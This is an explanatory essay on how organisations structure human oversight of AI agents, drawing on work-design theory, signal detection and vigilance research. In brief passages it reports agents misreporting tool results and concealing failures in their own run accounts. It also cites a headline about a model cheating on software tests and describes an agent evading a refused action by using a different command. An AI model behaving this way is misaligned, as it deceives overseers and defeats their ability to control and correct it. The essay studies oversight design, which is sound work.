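# Designing task structure for human oversight of AI agents

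## What an overseer of AI agents does

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built on a large language model, that uses tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. An overseer is a person responsible for noticing when an AI system goes wrong and intervening. Overseers of agents allow or refuse particular actions, watch runs in progress and review results afterwards, and for most of that time little is wrong. Whether they stay attentive and able to act when it matters depends largely on task structure, which is the way an organisation divides, orders, checks and assigns work between agent and overseer.

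Neither "agent" nor "oversight" has a settled meaning. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agent systems, notes several rival definitions of "agent" and does not choose among them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a broad working definition of oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, who typically has authority to influence its operation or effects. This includes stopping a system while it runs and reversing a bad decision later.

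### From one output to a run of many steps

For most of the history of AI oversight, overseers checked whether a single output, such as a risk score or a diagnosis, was right. Chatbots made that harder because a long text or a piece of code often has no single correct version to compare it with. Agents take a sequence of actions between the request and the result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that draws on earlier studies, argues that someone who reviews only the outputs cannot reliably catch what goes wrong along the way.

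A coding agent told to repair a failing test might read files, install a package, edit the code, run the test again and report success. The repaired code may be fine even if the package is malicious or an earlier step deleted a folder without anyone noticing. An agent may also call a tool that does not exist or misreport what a real tool returned, and every later step then builds on the error. The overseer cannot rely only on the agent's own account of the run, since Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which such accounts concealed failures. When several agents work together, a failure may come from how they interact, as when one does not pass on information that another needs.

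The overseer has to follow the agent's plan, remember what has already happened and judge what the next step could lead to. The overseer is often also the user, who wants the job done and would rather not be interrupted.

These runs have quickly grown longer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures their length with a "time horizon". It rates each task by how long a human expert would take, and an agent's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives Mythos Preview's result as at least 16 hours and attributes the warning to the fact that only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long.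 METR published new measurements using longer tasks on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that puts the newest models at about a working week. The figure is third-hand but fits the earlier trend.

A time horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long an agent runs unattended, and agents usually finish much faster than people do. It also comes mostly from software tasks with a clear, automatic test of success. Agents do worse where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in the November round, METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. This is awkward for overseers, because work that can't be checked automatically is what most needs a person to check it.

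Agents also run side by side. By mid-October 2026, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least 4 agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16, according to a Russian news report on the company's figures, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The same report puts agent activity at 5.7 eight-hour "agent workdays" per researcher per day, or about 46 hours. A researcher who spent an eight-hour day only watching would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent activity. OpenAI's researchers are surely among the heaviest users, so these numbers show where practice may be heading rather than what is typical.

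Agents often fail at their tasks in ordinary ways. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight, so an overseer who checks the quality of the work will often find faults. Harmful actions are presumably much rarer, and an overseer looking for them can spend a long day reviewing only harmless ones.

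### Before, during and after a run

A person can oversee an agent before it starts by setting which folders it may open, how much it may spend, and which actions require an approval request (a point at which the agent stops until a person allows or refuses its next action). Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this anticipatory oversight. They add that someone must be able to look at how the system behaves and revise these limits, because otherwise the limits are just part of the design.

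Most people picture oversight as a person watching an agent during a run, ready to stop it. Baum and Laux call oversight "synchronous" when the person can intervene before an output takes effect. Reviewing a batch of finished decisions the next morning is also synchronous, provided nobody has released them yet.

Review after the fact can only improve later decisions, not the one under review. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed university tutors who did this kind of review. The tutors read logs of students' conversations with an AI learning assistant and wrote feedback on its answers. With agents, the usefulness of such review depends largely on whether an action can be undone. A reviewer can restore an earlier version of a file, but cannot take back a password that an agent has posted in public.

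Oversight at any one of the three times is not sufficient by itself. Limits set in advance require attention only once, but people choose agents for their flexibility, and no one can list beforehand everything a flexible system might do. Someone watching an agent can respond to surprises, but agents act faster than people can read. Baum and Laux use a self-driving car to illustrate how oversight can be divided between these times. The driver cannot correct an emergency stop as it happens, but can adjust beforehand how readily the car brakes. They suggest that fast, opaque agents may also shift oversight towards limits set in advance, though they leave developing that idea to later work.

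### In the loop and on the loop

In a hypothetical case, a reviewer at a software company receives 400 approval requests from coding agents in an eight-hour day, and 2 of them are harmful. Even without breaks, the reviewer has an average of 72 seconds for each request.

This reviewer is "in the loop", which Baum and Laux define as a position where the process cannot produce its result without the person's contribution. They compare this position to a gate. If the company instead lets each action go ahead unless the reviewer objects within a minute, the reviewer is "on the loop", outside a process that runs without help but still able to correct it. Baum and Laux compare this second position to a switch. An established scale of automation, by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, puts the two arrangements on neighbouring rungs. Baum and Laux think they differ in kind, because when the reviewer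 does nothing, the action waits in the first arrangement and proceeds in the second.

A gate therefore protects against an absent reviewer, but not against one who clicks "approve" without reading. This is the basis of Baum and Laux's best-known claim, that a gate passed as routine is not oversight. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor a process consciously and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. A person who clicks through every request is in the loop but doesn't meet this definition. The claim follows from the definitions, so no experiment could confirm or refute it. Usage records are the evidence for how often reviewers actually approve requests without reading them.

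A stronger version of the claim is harder to accept. Baum and Laux hold that oversight is always an on-the-loop role, which seems to imply that a reviewer who carefully reads all 400 requests and refuses the 2 harmful ones is not overseeing anything when acting as a gate. Sterz and colleagues, including Baum, give a broader definition that does not imply this. The difficulty is also partly resolved because one person can hold both roles in different processes. The reviewer acts as a gate when asked to approve the deletion of a particular file, but can also watch the whole run from outside and stop it. Most steps in the run never trigger a request. The weaker version is enough for designing tasks, because it already implies that the number of approvals is not evidence of oversight.

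Someone who holds both roles may lose the distance needed to judge the process, because they are part of it and their clicks keep the work moving. Baum and Laux propose a second, independent group of people who look at patterns across many decisions. Where one person must do both jobs, they propose a system that shows when that person's judgements depart from an independent benchmark. They expect either measure to ease the tension between the roles without removing it.

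### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and from this they derive four conditions a reviewer needs in order to do more than approve or block work. Task structure can supply or remove each of these conditions.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference. The reviewer has it if the request arrives before the agent deletes the file and the agent waits for a response, but loses it if the agent can reach the same result with another command that triggers no request. In that case, the "refuse" button is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, which only seems to influence the system.

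Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see the risk and how to avert it. A reviewer with 72 seconds may learn enough from a request that shows the agent's goal and last few steps, but would not from a line of code alone. People who see a system's verdict first tend to notice whatever agrees with it, so a reviewer may judge better by forming a view before seeing the agent's assessment.

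Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through, which includes keeping one's attention on the task. Their example is a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, whose mind wanders because of the uneventful job rather than any flaw in their character. Attention can wander in the same way during an unbroken day of reviewing 398 harmless requests and 2 harmful ones, and laboratory experiments on rare events have examined why. An employer could divide the queue into shorter sessions with other work between them.

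The last condition is fitting intentions, which means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due. Suppose the company requires a written report for every refusal but nothing for an approval. A reviewer who has doubts but could not easily explain them in writing now has a reason to approve the action. Sterz and colleagues describe this as a way that accountability can backfire, although it usually makes people more careful.

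On this account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for an outcome. An effective overseer is morally responsible and also has fitting intentions. This definition can be used to examine a job description. If a company says a reviewer answers for every approved action but gives the reviewer only 72 seconds and a line of code to go on, it has not provided the conditions for that responsibility.

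All of this is conceptual work. Sterz and colleagues also list sixteen factors that help or hinder the four conditions, based on existing research and their own reasoning, but they did not test the scheme as a whole. They list good job design as supporting epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, but not causal power. That seems right, because an overseer whose stop button is disconnected cannot use it, however interesting the work is.

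### Hits, misses and false alarms

To compare task structures, a company needs to measure how well its overseers detect trouble. Langer, Baum and Schlicker, in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat effective oversight as detecting errors reliably and intervening effectively. They model detection with signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, take the same approach to monitoring. In their account, overseers search for cues that something is wrong and may miss them because of a poor interface or too little time, attention, motivation or training.

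The vocabulary is small. When the reviewer refuses a harmful request, that is a hit. Approving a harmful request is a miss, and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm. Two separate properties of the reviewer lie behind these counts. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer tells harmful requests from harmless ones. The criterion is how much evidence the reviewer wants before objecting, and some authors call it response bias. In the standard version of the theory, which assumes that the evidence for harm varies along a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of request, sensitivity is

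d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the curve, in standard deviations.

The invented case shows why the two need to be separated. The reviewer sees 40,000 requests over 100 working days, and 200 of them are harmful. The table gives the expected results for four reviewers.

| Reviewer | d′ | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Decisions correct |
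|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | – | 0 | 200 | 0 | 99.5% |
| Objects readily | 2.5 | 160 | 40 | 1,990 | 94.9% |
| Same sensitivity, wants more evidence | 2.5 | 113 | 87 | 398 | 98.8% |
| Higher sensitivity | 3.2 | 160 | 40 | 398 | 98.9% |

The reviewer who never refuses anything has the highest share of correct decisions of the four. The second and third reviewers are equally good at telling the cases apart and differ only in their criterion for refusing an action. The third stops the agents without cause about 4 times a day, compared with about 20 for the second, but lets through 47 more harmful actions. Only the fourth reduces the interruptions without letting through those extra harmful actions.

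A change in task structure can affect the reviewer's sensitivity or criterion. The rule about written reports would raise the criterion, so the reviewer would refuse less often and miss more harmful requests, with no change in the ability to tell good requests from bad. Showing the agent's previous steps should raise sensitivity. A manager who looked only at the number of refusals might not be able to tell which had changed. The reviewer would not learn much from a normal day either, since it includes only two harmful requests and a miss may go unnoticed for months.

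The theory suits individual approval requests better than whole runs. It treats each request as a separate trial with a right answer, but an agent can do damage through a series of steps that each deserved approval on their own. A reviewer could therefore judge each of the 400 requests correctly and still miss the harm.

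## Theories of motivating work, applied to overseers and agents

Work design is the content and organisation of a person's tasks, activities, relationships and responsibilities. Psychologists began studying it after factory managers divided skilled jobs into short, repeated operations to raise output, and many workers responded with strikes, absence and resignations. In *Does the Evidence and Theory Support the Good Work Design Principles?*, a review funded by Safe Work Australia, Parker quotes a petrochemical technician who said they left their brain at the gate at the start of every shift. Someone who approves 400 agent requests a day could easily stop thinking about their work in the same way.

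### The job characteristics model

*Motivation through the Design of Work* (Hackman and Oldham, 1976) sets out the most influential theory in the field, which explains why people make an effort when nobody is pushing them. It proposes that people feel good when they learn that they personally have done well at something they care about, and that they keep trying in order to feel that way again. This requires three psychological states. The person must find the work worthwhile (experienced meaningfulness), feel accountable for how it turns out (experienced responsibility) and know how well they are doing it (knowledge of results). The theory predicts that the motivation will fade if any of the three is missing.

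Five characteristics of the job are supposed to produce these states:

- **Skill variety** is the range of different activities, and so of skills, that the job calls for.
- **Task identity** is how far the job lets a person complete a whole piece of work, from the beginning to a visible outcome.
- **Task significance** is how much the job affects other people's lives or work. Tightening nuts on aircraft brakes has more of it than filling boxes with paper clips, even if the two jobs take similar skill.
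- **Autonomy** is the person's freedom to schedule the work and choose how to do it.
- **Feedback** is how far doing the work itself gives the person clear information about their performance.

The first three contribute to meaningfulness, autonomy to responsibility, and feedback to knowledge of results. Hackman and Oldham expected a job with all five to bring high motivation, good work, satisfaction, and low absence and turnover. They also expected stronger effects in people who want to learn and develop at work, a trait they called growth need strength.

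The job of reviewing 400 requests does badly on most of the list. Each request calls for the same kind of judgement and shows only a small part of someone else's project. The queue sets the pace. The work is significant, since a harmful action could hurt customers or colleagues, but the reviewer almost never finds out whether an approval was a mistake.

### Scoring the reviewer's job

Hackman and Oldham combined the five characteristics into one number:

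motivating potential = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback.

Researchers usually score each characteristic from 1 to 7, so the result can range from 1 to 343. The table applies the formula to invented scores for two versions of the reviewer's job. In the second version, the reviewer follows fewer assignments from the agent's first plan to the finished result, chooses when to check the work, and later learns how it turned out.

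| | Approves 400 separate requests | Follows whole pieces of work |
|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | 2 | 5 |
| Task identity | 2 | 5 |
| Task significance | 5 | 5 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 4 |
| Feedback | 1 | 4 |
| Motivating potential | 6 | 80 |
| Simple sum of the five | 12 | 23 |

The second job scores about 13 times as high by the formula, but less than twice as high by a simple sum of the characteristics. Most of that difference comes from the multiplication, which lets one very low factor keep the whole score low. In the first job, raising feedback alone from 1 to 4 would increase the motivating potential from 6 to 24, while raising skill variety alone from 2 to 5 would increase it only to 8. Either change would add three points to the simple sum. A manager who trusted the formula would therefore improve feedback first, and would expect little from more variety until then.

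That advice depends on multiplying the scores, which requires a score of 4 to mean twice as much as a score of 2. Questionnaire ratings rarely justify that, as Hackman and Oldham acknowledged. They compared several ways of combining the characteristics in their own data. Their formula had correlations of 0.46, 0.49 and 0.63 with three measures of motivation and satisfaction, and the simple sum had correlations of 0.51, 0.52 and 0.67. They considered the differences too small to matter in practice, but the more complex formula clearly had no advantage. *A review of research on the Job Characteristics Model* later found no evidence for the multiplicative score either, and preferred a simple additive index. The formula doesn't prove that feedback is the best place to start with this reviewer, but it may still be, because a score of 1 leaves the most room for improvement.

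The formula also has no term for workload. The second job would score 80 whether the reviewer had to follow five agents or fifty.

People can easily dispute invented scores, so a company would need an agreed way to assign them. *Applying Job Design Criteria for Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (Hamouche, Dettling and Wäfler, 2025) describes high, medium and low levels of each characteristic for people who work with AI. For example, a job has low task variety if the person mainly monitors the AI, carries out its instructions or picks from its options. It has high task identity if the person plans, prepares, carries out and follows up a complete task. Hamouche and colleagues based these descriptions on earlier literature and have not yet tested them in workplaces.

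Some of their top ratings would be odd targets for a company that uses agents. For example, they add problem solving, among other characteristics, from a later extension of the model, and a job rates high on it only when the AI provides no solutions. Such an agent would have little use. The descriptions are more helpful for identifying what a reviewer has lost through automation than as scores to maximise.

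### What the studies found

Hackman and Oldham tested the model on 658 employees in 62 different jobs at seven organisations. The employees described their jobs and feelings in a questionnaire. Managers rated each employee's effort and the quality and quantity of their work, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a measure of effectiveness.

Motivating potential scores had median correlations of between 0.43 and 0.58 with motivation and satisfaction, but only 0.24 with rated effectiveness. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation the scores accounted for, which was roughly 18 to 34% for motivation and satisfaction and about 6% for effectiveness.

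Part of this gap may come from the method. The same people described their jobs and reported how satisfied they were, so a cheerful person might have rated both highly, as Hackman and Oldham themselves pointed out. They also had researchers watch each job for an hour or two. The researchers' descriptions agreed fairly well with the employees' (a median correlation of 0.65), which suggests that the employees were describing real features of the work.

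Two reviews have since pooled much more data. *The Validity of the Job Characteristics Model* (Fried and Ferris, 1987) reviewed nearly 200 studies and combined the results of many of them in a meta-analysis. It found that job characteristics were related to both attitudes and behaviour. Most of the disagreement between studies came from statistical artefacts, but the link between job characteristics and performance really did vary from study to study, partly, it seems, with people's growth need strength. An average across many occupations is therefore a poor guide to how much redesign would improve overseers' performance.

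Humphrey, Nahrgang and Morgeson (2007), in *Integrating motivational, social, and contextual work design features*, covered 259 studies with 219,625 participants. Motivational characteristics explained 34% of the variance in job satisfaction and 25% of the variance in subjective (rated) performance. This gap is much narrower than in the 1976 data, although the two results are not directly comparable because the later review used a wider set of characteristics. Social characteristics, such as support from colleagues, are not in the original model. They explained a further 17% of the variance in satisfaction and 9% in performance.

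The evidence on task variety is inconsistent. In the 1976 data, variety had the weakest link of the five job characteristics with rated effectiveness, at 0.07, while autonomy and feedback had the strongest, at 0.19 and 0.21. *Analysing the Job Characteristics Model* (DeVaro et al., 2007) compared whole establishments and found something close to the opposite, with task variety more strongly related to performance measures, including product quality, than to satisfaction. It is therefore unclear whether rotating reviewers between different kinds of work would improve their reviewing or their satisfaction.

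Almost all of this research compares people in different jobs at one point in time, and relatively few studies have changed a job and measured what happened. People in better jobs may perform well because good workers get those jobs. There is strong evidence that people like varied, self-directed work with clear results, but weaker evidence that giving them such work makes them perform better.

### Self-determination theory and the SMART model

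Self-determination theory starts from the person rather than the job. It holds that people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy (the sense of acting by choice), competence (being able to do things well), and relatedness (connection with other people). People are more likely to do work for its own sake when it meets these needs. For a reviewer, having every minute scheduled by a queue undermines autonomy, and never learning about mistakes undermines competence. Someone who reviews alone all day may also lack relatedness, which has no counterpart among Hackman and Oldham's five characteristics.

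Working in this tradition, Gagne and Olafsen (2025) conclude that organisations should put more attention and resources into work design than into pay, but they also cite meta-analyses of experiments in which financial incentives were associated with better performance. Rewarding careful reviewing with a bonus would be difficult, though, because careful reviewing is hard to observe.

Self-determination theory describes what people need but gives less detail on which features of a job provide it. Sharon Parker and Caroline Knight's SMART model is meant to supply that detail. It groups decades of findings into five characteristics of work: stimulating, mastery, autonomous, relational and tolerable. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) combined the model with workshops on overseeing an AI grading system to derive twelve design considerations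 for oversight interfaces. The five characteristics closely match the categories Parker and Grote (2020) used earlier in *Automation, Algorithms, and Beyond* to describe how technology changes jobs, and those categories help show what each characteristic covers.

**Stimulating** work is varied and interesting and uses the person's skills. A software engineer who spends the day approving an agent's routine file edits uses very few of them. The company could mix in other work, such as investigating a failed run or writing the limits for the next one.

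**Mastery** covers feedback and the other things people need to become good at a job, including a clear role and chances to practise. Role clarity is easy to overlook in oversight. A reviewer may not know whether they are supposed to catch bad code, dangerous actions or both, and these require different kinds of reading. A reviewer who refuses two requests a day also gets little practice at deciding what to do about a harmful one.

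**Autonomous** work gives people a say in when they work, how they work and what they decide. A reviewer might have the authority to refuse any request but no control over when requests arrive or how long each one can wait.

The **relational** part is contact with and support from other people. Reviewers would have more of this if they could consult a second reviewer about a borderline request or talk with the team whose systems they are protecting.

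Finally, **tolerable** work keeps demands within what a person can sustain. This adds workload, which the motivating potential score leaves out. An overseer with 72 seconds for each request may have too little time, however interesting the requests are. Quiet work can also be demanding. Parker cites a review that links cardiovascular disease to jobs requiring constant vigilance to avoid disaster.

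SMART is the better checklist for an overseer's job because it includes colleagues and workload. The older model is still useful because it emphasizes whole pieces of work. These are not among the five SMART headings, but they matter a lot when an agent's work reaches the overseer in fragments.

### The same characteristics in an agent's assignment

These theories are about people, but several of the characteristics describe how work is arranged. Those characteristics also apply to an agent's assignment, whether or not the agent has needs or finds anything meaningful. The overseer's job depends on whether the agent gets a whole task or part of one, whether the method is fixed or left open, whether the agent receives information about its results while it works, and who has to answer for the outcome.

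Suppose a company wants agents to move its customer records to a new database. The agents would export the records, convert them, import them and delete the old copy.

If one agent has the **whole assignment**, its overseer can judge each step against a single purpose and follow a single record of the run. The run is long, though, and an early mistake in the conversion could affect everything after it. If the company gives each step to a different agent, each piece is shorter and easier to check, and the handovers are natural places to stop. But the overseer then has to work out how the steps are connected. The last agent's request to delete the old records may look reasonable to someone who cannot see that the import lost a tenth of them.

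The company can divide the work among agents without dividing it among overseers. One person could receive all the requests from the database move, in order, with the original goal and the results so far. This would raise the task identity of the overseer's job, even if each agent still worked on a fragment.

**Freedom of method** changes what the overseer compares the agent's actions with. If the company specifies each command in advance, the overseer has the fairly simple task of looking for departures from the list. However, someone has to write that list, and it will fail when the records contain something unexpected. If the company specifies only the result, the agent can adapt, but the overseer must judge methods that nobody foresaw, which takes more expertise and more time per decision. The company could also leave the method open within firm limits, for instance by letting the agent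 choose how to convert the records but giving it no access to the only copy. Some proposals grade agents by levels of autonomy, which partly reflect this choice.

Giving an agent more freedom can leave its overseer with less. If the agent decides when to stop and ask, its requests determine the order and timing of the overseer's work. Hamouche and colleagues rate a job low on autonomy when the AI largely determines the timing and sequence of a person's tasks. The company could instead have the agent save questions that can wait, and continue with work it can undo, until the overseer is ready to look.

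**Feedback during the run** lets an agent correct some of its own mistakes. An automatic check that counts the records before and after each step would catch the lost tenth without human help. Such feedback is worth having, but it removes the obvious problems and leaves the overseer with rarer ones that the check could not detect. Better feedback for the agent can therefore make the overseer's job more monotonous and more difficult.

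If the overseer can give a reason for refusing a request and see the revised plan, both the overseer and the agent get feedback. The agent learns why it was refused, and the overseer learns what the intervention changed. If the overseer can only refuse, the agent may try a slightly different command and generate another request.

A person or an organisation must also **answer for the result**, since a company cannot discipline an agent or ask it for compensation. Giving one person responsibility for the whole database move avoids gaps between reviewers, provided that person can see the whole run and stop it. If reviewers were instead answerable only for the actions they approved, four of them could each make a defensible decision about one step while nobody answered for the missing records.

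Naming someone as responsible does not ensure that they feel responsible. Hackman and Oldham expected this feeling to come from autonomy, but in their data it was related almost equally to all five job characteristics, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.37. They considered this a serious problem for that part of their model. If the finding applies to overseers, a company that wants them to feel accountable for an agent's work may have to improve the whole job rather than rely on a clause in the contract.

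### Motivation and the detection of rare errors

The main objection to applying these theories to oversight is that they predict how people feel about their work better than they predict whether people will notice a rare harmful action. A reviewer could be satisfied with the job and still approve all of the day's harmful requests.

The objection is stronger than the correlations alone suggest because of how performance was measured. Hackman and Oldham relied on managers' ratings of effort, quality and quantity. A manager rating the reviewer could easily see how many requests they processed, but not how many harmful ones they missed, so fast, careless approval could earn a high rating. Even the 25% that Humphrey and colleagues report for subjective performance is therefore little evidence about missed errors.

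Hackman and Oldham also did not intend their model to explain attention. They wrote that it does not directly address the harmful effects of repetitive work, and pointed to activation theory for that. According to activation theory, people become less alert as a situation becomes familiar and recover after a rest. On this view, rotating the reviewer to other work might help even if the new work were no more meaningful. Whether the benefit would last was an open question in 1976.

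There is also evidence that motivating jobs can produce more mistakes. *Work Redesign* (Campion, Mumford and colleagues, 2005) compares several traditions of job design. The motivational tradition recommends variety and autonomy, and its typical drawbacks include errors, stress and extra training. The human factors tradition recommends giving people less information to process, which reduces errors and accidents but makes work boring and monotonous. An overseer's job doesn't fit this comparison neatly, because a bored overseer may stop looking and make errors as a result.

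Campion and colleagues do not treat the trade-off as inevitable. They cite research in which the costs were more likely when a redesign increased mental demands, as greater autonomy and skill use tend to, and less likely when it added feedback and social support. This research is a better reason to improve reviewers' feedback first than the fact that the motivating potential formula multiplies by feedback. The company could tell reviewers what later audits found and give them a colleague to consult, without making any single decision more complicated.

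Some evidence on the other side comes from work that resembles oversight. Parker and Grote describe a 1990 study by Wall and colleagues of operators of advanced manufacturing machines. The operators either only monitored the machines and left problems to specialists, or could also deal with problems themselves. System performance and well-being were higher when operators could deal with problems themselves. This supports letting overseers correct an agent's run as well as refuse its requests. Still, the operators may have done better because they could act at once, not because they noticed more. The benefit was also greatest where problems were frequent or hard to predict, whereas harmful requests are rare in the reviewer's queue.

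Parker also reports a workplace safety study that followed manufacturing employees over time and found that those with more autonomy complied better with safety rules, apparently because they were more committed to the organisation. She cites a meta-analysis of 203 studies in which autonomy, and especially support, were associated with greater engagement, which in turn predicted safer working. These findings are relevant to oversight because reading a request before approving it is also a rule that a reviewer can follow or ignore, although following a rule is different from spotting a hidden fault.

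A reviewer can miss a harmful request by approving it unread, or by reading it and seeing nothing wrong. A job designed using these theories could plausibly reduce the first kind of miss, because reviewers can decide to read. It would help less with the second, which depends on the reviewer's expertise, what the request shows, and lapses of attention that even a willing reviewer may be unable to prevent.

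Motivation could also lower the reviewer's criterion, so that they flag more actions, without improving their sensitivity. The company would therefore have to count false alarms as well as hits to tell whether a new job design had worked. The reviewer who follows whole pieces of work will probably read more of what the agent did, but could read all of it carefully and still not recognise a malicious package.

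## Laboratory experiments on watching for rare events

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) recounts that in 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. The operators were at war and presumably cared about finding the submarines, so a lack of motivation is unlikely to have been the whole problem.

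### Mackworth's clock test

Mackworth reduced the operators' job to a simple test. A pointer moved round a plain dial in small jumps, about one every second. About 12 times in half an hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped twice the usual distance, and the watcher had to press a button. A session usually lasted two hours. Roughly 1 jump in 150 was double-length, which is close to the hypothetical reviewer's rate of 2 harmful requests in 400.

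Watchers' detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour, then more slowly over the rest of the session, according to an account published by the National Academies. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and hundreds of laboratory studies have since reproduced it.

Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of about 75 years of research, reports that a half-hour break, a telephone call during the session, or telling watchers how well they were doing could reduce or remove it. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment with a similar clock, 30-second breaks every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

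A company could easily give its reviewer short breaks. Telling the reviewer how accurate they were would be harder, because the experimenter knows which jumps were double, but the company does not know which approved requests were harmful. It would have to audit a sample of approvals, or plant known faults among the real requests (seeded errors) and report how many the reviewer caught.

### What makes the decline steeper

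How well people watch for rare events depends largely on the event rate (how many things they must judge each minute) and on whether they must compare each one with something in memory. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1979 experiment by Parasuraman that varied both. Some people listened for a faint tone inside a burst of noise, so everything they needed was in the sound itself. Others heard a tone every time and had to remember its usual loudness to notice when it was slightly louder. The sounds came either 15 or 30 times a minute. Every group reported fewer signals as the 45 minutes went on, but only the people with the fast rate and the memory comparison became less able to tell signals from other sounds.

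A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, covering 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies, found losses of sensitivity in many more situations. Sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions, including some with slow rates and no memory comparison. Only three conditions combined a slow rate, a memory comparison and symbolic material such as letters or digits. The hypothetical reviewer's job combines all three, with one request every 72 seconds, a goal to remember and text to read, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence about jobs like it.

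The effect of signal strength is less clear. Two early researchers, Broadbent and Gregory, suggested that sensitivity falls during a session only when the signals are hard to make out. Klein and Feltmate reject this because another early study found the same kind of fall in easy and difficult versions of a task. People miss more weak signals than strong ones, but this difference may be present from the start of the session.

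How long a signal lasts may matter more. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals stay in view until the watcher responds. An approval request stays on the screen in this way, unlike a double jump, which is over in an instant.

### Overwork or boredom

In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argue that sustained watching is demanding and uses up a limited mental capacity faster than it can recover. Researchers had long assumed that watching was undemanding and that people became drowsy because too little was happening. Warm and colleagues draw on people's ratings of their workload, measurements of brain activity, and reports of distress that increase with the difficulty of the task. Grier and colleagues (2003) likewise attribute failures to a loss of processing resources rather than to low arousal.

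On the rival account, the task is too dull to hold people's attention, so their minds wander. Helton and Russell (2015) call the two accounts overload and underload theories. Both can explain why people find watching tiring, since it takes effort to keep thinking about something boring, so workload ratings can't show which theory is right.

Mackworth's telephone call fits the underload theory better, because it restored detection while giving the watcher something extra to do. The 30-second breaks also seem short for restoring an exhausted capacity, although the overload theory could still explain their effect if recovery is quick. Klein and Feltmate doubt any single theory will explain every case, and think several causes often operate together.

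The two theories call for different changes to the reviewer's job. If reviewing exhausts people, the company should shorten the sessions and simplify each decision. If it bores them, the company should add other work, though that might make an exhausted reviewer perform worse. Short breaks are a sensible first step under either theory.

### Worse judgement or more reluctance

Someone who detects fewer signals as a session goes on may have become less able to recognise them (lower sensitivity) or may want more evidence before responding (a higher criterion). The person may also have lapses, in which they stop attending to the task and respond regardless of what they are shown. Researchers have argued about these possibilities since 1963, when two of the first studies to apply signal detection theory to the problem reached opposite conclusions.

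Thomson, Besner and Smilek revived the argument in 2016. They pointed out that watchers in many modern experiments make almost no false alarms. When the criterion rises, hits and false alarms should both fall, but false alarms that are already near zero can barely fall further. The standard formula then shows a loss of sensitivity when watchers have only become more reluctant to report a signal.

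Suppose a watcher makes no false alarms at any point, and an analyst enters a false-alarm rate of 0.5% because d′ cannot be calculated from a rate of zero. If hits fall from 90% to 75%, the calculated d′ falls from 3.86 to 3.25, even though the watcher may have become no worse at telling signals from non-signals.

To avoid this problem, Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond to the names of four-legged animals in a stream of words. For one group, they added the names of animals without four legs, which were tempting enough to produce false alarms. When they compared only the responses to these two kinds of animal, the criterion had risen but sensitivity had not fallen. Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues (2018), in *Can vigilance tasks be administered online*, gave the task to 130 people in a laboratory and replicated the results when they used nonparametric and corrected measures. However,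 Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017), in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings*, object that Thomson and colleagues used an unconventional task and misread earlier research. Klein and Feltmate also think that rejecting every reported loss of sensitivity goes too far.

Newer studies vary the signal's strength from trial to trial and plot how often people respond at each strength. A change in the criterion moves this curve sideways, a loss of sensitivity makes it flatter, and lapses lower its top. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, found all three changes in 99 young adults. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, a preprint with 356 participants, found a higher criterion and more lapses but decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. Its reanalysis of an earlier study attributed that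 study's apparent loss of sensitivity to a poorly specified model.

One of these newer experiments comes fairly close to an overseer's work. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley asked people to imagine they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds, participants saw activity readings from four servers and judged whether the readings together indicated an attack. Normal readings averaged 490 and malicious ones 510, and the two overlapped so much that no cut-off could separate them perfectly. One display in five was malicious. The analysis covered 180 people, who each did the task for 12 minutes.

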